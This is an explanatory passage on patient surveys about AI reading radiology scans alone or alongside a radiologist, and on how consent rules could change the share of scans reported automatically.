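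For a different question in the same poll, detailed results from the Royal College of Radiologists show that 37% of people were comfortable with AI analysing scans instead of a human radiologist, about as many as were uncomfortable. The 5% is therefore a poor measure of how many people would refuse an automatic normal report. Among people with a long-term illness, who are likely to have more scans, 32% were comfortable with AI in healthcare generally, compared with 41% of healthy people.

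Surveys also show much more patient support for AI working with a radiologist than for AI alone. In the Irish survey of 1,041 patients, 20.4% would allow AI to be the only reader and 67.3% would allow a radiologist and AI together, according to AuntMinnie's *Patients support AI in radiology, but not as a standalone reader*. About two thirds would prefer a radiologist even if AI were more accurate. Applied Radiation Oncology's *A small percentage of Women Trust AI Alone to Interpret Mammograms* (2025) reports that in a Texas survey of 518 women, 4% were comfortable with AI alone reading their mammograms and about 71% were comfortable with AI as a second reader.

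These questions were about AI reading scans by itself, not about a system that passes every doubtful image to a radiologist. They also didn't compare getting a report within minutes with waiting up to a month. People might be more willing to accept automatic reports if they knew about the referrals and shorter waits, or less willing if they knew that no radiologist would read some scans that show cancer.

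In the Irish survey, 96% of patients wanted hospitals to tell them when AI is used for reporting, and more than half wanted to give written consent. Nash and colleagues propose labelling automatic reports as AI-generated, telling patients how to ask for a radiologist's opinion, and letting them opt out.

How much work automation saves could depend on the form of consent. With an opt-out, most patients would probably stay in the automated stream. If hospitals had to ask each patient first, and only 20.4% agreed, the same share that accepted AI as sole reader in Ireland, an automated share of 65% would fall to about 13%.
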